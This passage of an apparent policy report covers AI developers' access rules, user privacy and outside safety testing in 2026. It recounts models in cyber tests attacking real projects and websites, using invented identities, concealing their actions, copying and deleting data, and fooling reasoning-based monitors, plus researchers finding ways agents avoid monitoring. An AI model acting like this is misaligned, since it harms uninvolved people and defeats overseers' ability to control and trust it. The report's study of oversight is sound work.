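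For a safety researcher, a silent change is worse than a ban. If a model solves 80 of 100 test problems but the altered version solves 60, the researcher will publish 60 without knowing it is wrong. After a ban, they would at least know there was a problem. The exception for researchers protects only those the developer has recognised, so an independent critic would have to register with the company to be sure of getting unaltered results. Where a developer is unsure who a user is, it should limit or suspend the account openly and allow an appeal. This would not corrupt anyone's research, though it would alert some distillers that the developer had noticed them, which is why the agencies favour secrecy.

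### The cost of being logged

Registering also makes researchers easier to monitor. Someone developing a new attack on Claude has to test it on Claude, so Anthropic may have the attack in its logs weeks before the paper appears. The company could fix the weakness early, which would be good for users but would leave the researcher with a result nobody could reproduce. It could also prepare its reply to a critical study before the study was finished. None of the three cases above shows a developer doing this, but researchers have only the company's word that it does not. Facebook's closure of the Ad Observatory's accounts shows why some researchers would want a stronger assurance.

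Ordinary users have more to lose, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. A court can also override a company's promise to delete these conversations. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force until late September. Although the users had done nothing to attract attention, the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million of their conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the newspaper's side could search them for copied articles.

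The preservation order did not cover customers whose data OpenAI did not store. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this arrangement, called zero data retention, to some business customers. It is useful to hospitals and to researchers working with confidential interviews, but it would be just as useful to a distiller. Both companies therefore reserve the right to restrict it in their cyber programmes.

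Developers can keep some usage data and discard the rest. A log without conversations would still show shared payment details and coordinated timing. The developer could replace each card number with a code computed from a secret key. Two accounts with the same card would get the same code, but an analyst without the key could not recover the number. Software could also label each request by topic as it arrived, store the label and discard the text. However, a researcher whose request was mislabelled could then no longer use the text to prove the mistake.

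Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, analyses conversations without showing them to analysts. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that come from too few users, and a final check looks for any remaining private details. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

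As with the distillation campaigns, the offence in that network was visible only in the group. Before Anthropic could ban anyone, somebody had to trace the group description back to particular accounts, and the owners of those accounts then lost the protection it gave them. A developer could require approval for that step from a second person outside the team that handles criticism of its models, and tell the owners afterwards what it had opened.

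## Approved safety tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a routine test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody doubted AISI's identity or its reasons for testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it could switch off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot. Tests by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking ability for AI developers, also reached a real website. The stated purpose was honest in these cases, and vetting the testers more carefully would not have helped, because AI agents took the harmful actions while working unsupervised.

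### The AISI test

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network where an AI agent has to break into computers and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' screening programs, called cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

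Agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same task, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. It used a login token that another company's agent had left in public, and it tried unsuccessfully to make a server carrying attack code reachable from the internet.

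On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Until then, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

The maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but only in a narrow sense, since an agent had lied to real people and taken up their time. AISI accepts that in several cases only human vigilance prevented something worse. It then searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

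According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If each run of Mythos 5 had an independent 21% chance of going out of scope, another 20 runs would have about a 1% chance of all staying in scope. The real runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompts explain only part of Mythos 5's behaviour, because it sometimes went out of scope even when it had the instructions it needed.

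### What Mythos 5 did when told the target was real

During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. The team restarted the model from a summary of its own work, just as it was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Another program simulated all responses to the model's actions, so nothing it did could reach anyone.

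With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

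Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty.

Three in 25 is 12%, down sharply from every sample but still far too many if the target is a real person. The result may understate the effectiveness of written limits, because testers normally put them in the main instructions instead of a summary. The replays were also simulations, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for that reason. Even so, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

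### Tests that should have been offline

OpenAI's statement of 4 August also covered Irregular's tests. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One target's invented name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website through what appeared to be a basic security flaw, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular paused the tests and has found no impact beyond the site's own data. It also told OpenAI about related incidents in the same environment involving other laboratories, which OpenAI did not name.

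Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents of the same kind that Anthropic found at an unnamed testing partner. In one of them, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outsiders' systems after being unable to abort its task.

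| Test | Safeguards | Internet | How it came to light | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off | Open on purpose | Network monitoring, on the fourth day | Fake identities and malicious code aimed at real people; no successful attack found |
| Irregular: OpenAI models | Reduced | Open by mistake | Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July | Break-in at a real website |
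| Unnamed partner: four Claude models | Cyber safeguards off | Open by mistake | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Break-ins at several organisations; data copied and deleted |

The tests that were supposed to be offline did more damage than the one that was deliberately given internet access. A model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to think that the websites it reaches are part of the exercise. That is only a partial excuse, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers made this clearer in replays, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

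Anthropic began looking for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed in July that models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of transcripts that included January's Opus 4.6 incident. After discovering that incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

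### Testers as targets

Organisations approved to test models hold passwords and keys that other people want. In August, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates models for AI companies, disclosed two attempted attacks on its systems.

In March, a METR researcher put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A fault in the application silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the public for several days. An attacker found it and got the API key, the code that lets a program use a model, by asking the AI agent running there. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of free credits that a developer had given METR. The key had no spending limit, and METR didn't notice the usage because it was used to running large tests.

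The stolen key worked only for public models. METR keeps stricter control of keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and the researcher had none of those keys. The defences METR had described in February, including phishing-resistant logins and a list of approved devices, gave little protection to a key on someone's personal server.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to the most advanced models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent staff phishing messages and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished test data. Some of that data came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. The hackers had also tried that part of the site, but METR found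 no sign that they discovered the fault or saw private data. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security, made its credentials expire sooner and set spending alerts where it could.

A developer vetting a testing organisation therefore needs to know where the organisation's staff will keep the keys. The developer can also set an expiry date and a spending cap on each key, which limits what a thief can do even if the tester doesn't notice the theft.

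### New conditions for outside tests

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and had resumed them by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of organisations that test such models with reduced safeguards.

By default, a test must run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the keys must stay outside it. Testers check this before every evaluation. Checking the connections would probably have caught Irregular's error, but it would not reveal an unknown flaw in the sealing software. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to let the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside another sealed environment. Testers must also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that cannot find a permitted route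 is more likely to look for a forbidden one.

When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. For example, a tester could keep copies of common tools on an internal server, so that an agent can download them but cannot open an account on a public website.

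Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that there is no connection. If such a claim is false, the model has to guess what the tester wanted, but an instruction would still apply.

Test runs also need live monitoring. Anthropic requires a continuous monitor that checks the run against the exercise's scope, ends it if it goes outside that scope and alerts a person. The agreement should name that person and whoever takes over the next shift, since the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours. The monitor should not rely on the model's explanation of its actions. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 package attack because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. AISI's incident came to light through network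 traffic, which does not depend on the model's explanation.

Testers and developers also need to agree on incident reporting before anything goes wrong. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. The delay probably did little harm, because AISI had already stopped its runs, but another tester could have been running the same model in the same way. An agreement could set a reporting deadline in hours, name a contact on each side, and settle who informs the people affected and who may read the transcripts. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each would see the full transcripts and a larger group would see redacted ones.

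Early explanations should be provisional. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to staff as well as transcripts.

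In August, OpenAI announced that it would review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside tests, and its rules on isolation, monitoring and reporting. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened network controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI wants developers to agree on common technical practices but is not seeking to impose requirements on them (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

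### Whether tighter rules reduce outside scrutiny

Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as these incidents revealed. A sealed test might have missed it too, because models increasingly recognise simulations. Testers will lose some information by staying offline, but they cannot justify getting it by involving an open-source maintainer who never agreed to take part.

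The new rules also give the developer more influence over tests of its own model. If Anthropic refuses a tester internet access, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting the public or avoiding an embarrassing result. Social media researchers face the same problem when a platform rejects their application. Anthropic says it follows the new practices in its own tests. This helps, because a company has a harder time enforcing a rule selectively against others if it breaks the rule itself. Letting testers appeal to a body such as AISI would help more.

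The cost of the new conditions may also exclude smaller groups. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably afford live monitoring and extra security staff. Few university laboratories could match that, and the rest may have to test models with the safeguards on.

There is little evidence yet that the July incident has reduced outside testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Jones does not link this to the incident, and American policy may explain it better, since the US government had restricted exports of the previous generation over the summer and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that month, and METR evaluated Claude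 Opus 5.5 before its release. But Mythos 5.1 and Astra both came out while AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were on hold.

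## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work on its premises and examine how it tests and monitors its models. The four were Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it produces an answer; and METR, which was already testing OpenAI's models.

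The arrangement is in effect a secure enclave for safety research. The assessors work in a controlled environment on OpenAI's premises, and the company can remove confidential material from their reports before publication. UK Biobank needed a similar check on outputs to protect its volunteers, but OpenAI's check also protects the company the assessors are examining. Social media research has faced the same conflict of interest.

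### What outsiders could not test from a distance

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how outside testing usually worked. OpenAI gave METR (2026) API access to the final model and to a version without guard rails, along with the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used them, but they decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

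Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do damage while its developer uses it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy in use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Testing only the final version could not have caught Apollo's example, OpenAI's July incident, in which models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

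A few trials had given outside assessors closer access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

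A longer exercise at OpenAI had clearer results. METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, says that two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the company's monitoring. They also found that, when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. An outsider with only API access could not have found that gap, because it was in the company's procedures.

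### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The phrase has no settled meaning, since a company's employees do not all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues propose a fairly precise definition, under which evaluators would have access to the same systems, people and documents as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The assessment would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that the commitments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or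 if nobody acted on their findings.

Anthropic brought in outside assessors before OpenAI did. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that they have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

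Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had much weaker terms for its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

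OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, and it makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system. It makes less sense for a finding that a company neglected to monitor something, since nobody can exploit that once the monitoring is on. A fixed deadline for publication would keep the company from using repairs as a reason to postpone bad news.

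### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has common protocols for such matters as site security, disputes and conflicts of interest, but each group's assignment is different:

| Group | What it assesses | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, some staff |
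| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internal workings | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |

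(A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designer wanted.)

Transluce has published the most about the conditions it works under. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can use at least one model that OpenAI has not released, read raw chains of thought, and run some of their own tests. They may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

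OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee beforehand, and may screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether OpenAI objected to someone over security or because they were a known critic. OpenAI supplies the devices and workspace and pays for the computing. Transluce and its staff take no other payment for the pilot, which gives them one less reason to please the company.

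Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. That category is much wider than Anthropic's, because nearly everything the assessors see on site is non-public. If the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, Transluce may say so. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Internal models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and if Transluce found similar tendencies in an unreleased model, the public would not learn about them from its report.

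The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also appeal to that committee, either directly or after trying its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives. This lets Transluce take complaints outside management, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the most serious unresolved concerns should eventually go to a government body.

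Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims that guide the work. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to say that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect a model reasoning about it.

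Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo could check the monitor's own records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report. The rule keeps unverified claims out of a safety report, but it also gives OpenAI control over testimony about itself.

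METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is less clearly an outside assessment, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay separate, but any remaining chance of a sale to OpenAI makes it less independent than an assessor that OpenAI could never buy.

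### Where the pilots fall on a scale of access

There is a published scale for comparing such arrangements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper of which Charnock was also the lead author, defines three access levels:

- AL1: black-box access and minimal information. The evaluator sends questions and sees the answers.
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of the internals, and learns a good deal about how the developer built and tested the model.
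- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information. The evaluator can study and alter the model's weights and internal calculations, with full documentation.

The paper tries to clarify a vague standard in European law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The Code uses "appropriate" to mean whatever suits assessing the risk, whether that is best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper matches its three levels of access to these standards and expects the standards to change. Until a regulator settles on an interpretation, a company and its critics can both call their preferred level of access appropriate. The requirement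 also concerns model evaluations, so a signatory could probably meet it without having assessors work in its offices.

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol falls between AL1 and AL2, because METR saw the raw reasoning and a version without guard rails but little of the training. Transluce is at about AL2. METR's new assignment is at AL2, with richer information but only about a single run. Apollo's announced terms are also at AL2, and they approach AL3 on information because they include training data and records of OpenAI's interventions. Goodfire can analyse the model's internals, which gives it the deepest access to the model itself and puts it closest to AL3 in that respect.

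The scale leaves out much of what Altman promised. It measures how much an evaluator can learn about a model, but employee-like access also includes learning about the company. An evaluator could have the model's weights and all its documentation and still not know that staff are ignoring the monitor's alerts, which an employee would learn from talking to colleagues. OpenAI's pilots provide much less of this kind of access than Anthropic's arrangement with METR, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

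Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes the standard. If several evaluators report under the same headings, readers can compare OpenAI's terms with another developer's and see when terms get worse from year to year. But documenting conditions against a standard does not show that they meet it, so the useful part of Transluce's report will be any shortfalls it records.

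### The argument over Apollo's access

Critics objected within days. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the groups really seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

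Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but he concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The accord is easier to satisfy because it does not call for employee-like access.

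OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work there, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company has good reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site evaluators come across more trade secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and they recommend vetting, supervision and limits on what evaluators take away. But these measures control what an assessor does with information, and they do not explain why METR's staff can have broad access at Anthropic, which has similar secrets, while no outside assessor has it at OpenAI.

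In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give, and said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence decisions during talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

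OpenAI's announcement listed "models" and "checkpoints" in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, for the first stage of Apollo's work. This weakens Chen's answer, because OpenAI had not announced a narrow beginning. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced. It did have some discretion, since the announcement said "selected" without specifying how many models, and the two sides may still agree on more.

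Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. This seems right, at least for the claim about internal use. Evidence that a model had attempted subversion while working inside the company would be in the records of that work, so someone who has seen only part of one model's training cannot say that no model has ever done so.

### The dismissed researchers

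The programme had already drawn suspicion. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, allegedly for sharing information with METR. According to NPR, the three later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI announced the pilots, he wrote that Altman's pledge now looked like "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

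The allegation and the worry could both be well founded. A company is entitled to enforce a rule against employees passing on confidential material without permission, even to an approved evaluator. The company may also be cutting back the access it promised. The terms it published in November support that part of the researchers' account, but they are irrelevant to whether the three broke a rule.

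The dispute matters to the assessors either way, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak freely to METR, but the same conversation could put an OpenAI employee at risk. Someone who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will probably wait for written permission before talking to an assessor. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what staff may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

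### Tests that protect both sides' secrets

Engineers have developed mutually private evaluations, which test a model without the developer having to trust the evaluator with the weights, or the evaluator having to trust the developer with the questions. The evaluator may want to keep the questions private because a developer that has seen them can train the model to pass, and because questions about biological weapons can themselves be dangerous.

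One way to run such a test is in a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents stay encrypted in memory. Unlike the secure enclaves where people work, it is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. A test would go as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both read its code. The developer checks that the program cannot pass off the weights as a result, and the evaluator checks that it doesn't leak the questions.
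2. The processor loads the program, computes a short code from it (a hash) and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called remote attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, which only this enclave can decrypt.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a score.

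The evaluator learns the score but nothing about the weights, and the developer, who may also learn the score, does not see the questions. The attestation shows that the agreed program ran on a genuine chip, but not that the developer supplied the model it really uses. To check this, the program can also publish a hash of the weights, which the evaluator can compare with the hash of the model that later serves customers, provided the developer runs that service in attested hardware too. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), by Beers and Toner, describes how the non-profit OpenMined built such systems and tried them with Britain's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called.

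The method is harder to use with large models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Every chip has to provide proof of what it is running, and the connections between chips need protection too. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. In 2025, academics demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access, which the developer has if the test runs in its own data centre.

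Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip, but it is slow. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model and proves that the answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The developer still sees the questions, so this protects only the developer's side. One such system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, according to a 2024 paper. At 15 minutes each, 1,500 proofs would take about 16 days, for a model about 60 times smaller than Meta's Muse Spark Open. Other methods compute directly on encrypted questions and weights, which protects both sides but is also far too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

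These methods suit a fixed test, such as 1,500 questions with known answers, because the two sides have to agree on the program beforehand. Even with faster hardware, they would not replace the assessors at OpenAI. METR's researchers found out by looking around that nobody was monitoring certain training runs, and no one would have written a program to check for that. An enclave could take over the routine measurements and leave the people on site more time for this kind of open-ended investigation.

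### Whether disclosing the limits is enough

Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential to the pilot. Transluce has a similar right. It is unclear how much of the lost access these rights make up for.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model learned to deceive its developer during training. An assessor who can examine all of the training has an 80% chance of discovering this if it happened, and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model learned to deceive falls to about 2%. If she is allowed to examine only a quarter of the training, she has a 20% chance of discovering it, and finding nothing lowers the chance that it happened only to about 8%.

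If the assessor publishes that limit, her readers know to believe 8% rather than 2%, and the company can't present a narrow inspection as proof that nothing is wrong. But they remain nearly as uncertain as they were before she started. The real position may be worse, since the calculation assumes that the quarter she saw was typical, and a company that chooses the quarter can choose one it has already checked. Restricted access does less harm when the assessor finds something, because a single well-documented case of deception is important even if she saw only a small part of the training. Apollo's pilot could therefore expose a problem at OpenAI but could do little to rule one out.

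METR's work at Anthropic was a real test of the right to disclose, though the constraint was redaction rather than narrow access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a high-access study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

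Readers cannot check that judgement and have to trust METR. This is easier than trusting Anthropic about itself, because METR had seen the evidence and was not subject to a veto. When access is restricted, nobody outside the company has seen the missing material, so readers have no outsider to trust. A right to disclose limits therefore compensates fairly well for redactions but poorly for restricted access. Assessors can also disclose only the limits they know about. Transluce can list the documents OpenAI refused to show it, but not those it never learned existed. Interviews and Slack messages would have helped it find out about them.

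The right can still lead to better access if the company dislikes the publicity. Apollo used it that way in December, before it had any findings to report, and Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI felt the pressure. But assessors may hesitate to use it, because the company also decides whether to have them back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The details are not final, and the two will be negotiating them at about the time Transluce writes its account of what OpenAI withheld.

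## Weighing safety research against misuse

Apollo wants to see more of OpenAI's training because it expects to find things there that it could not learn from a model's answers. Whether a developer should agree to such a request depends on how much the added access would help safety research and how much it would help an attacker. Nobody has measured either well, but there is now some evidence on both.

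### What researchers need to see

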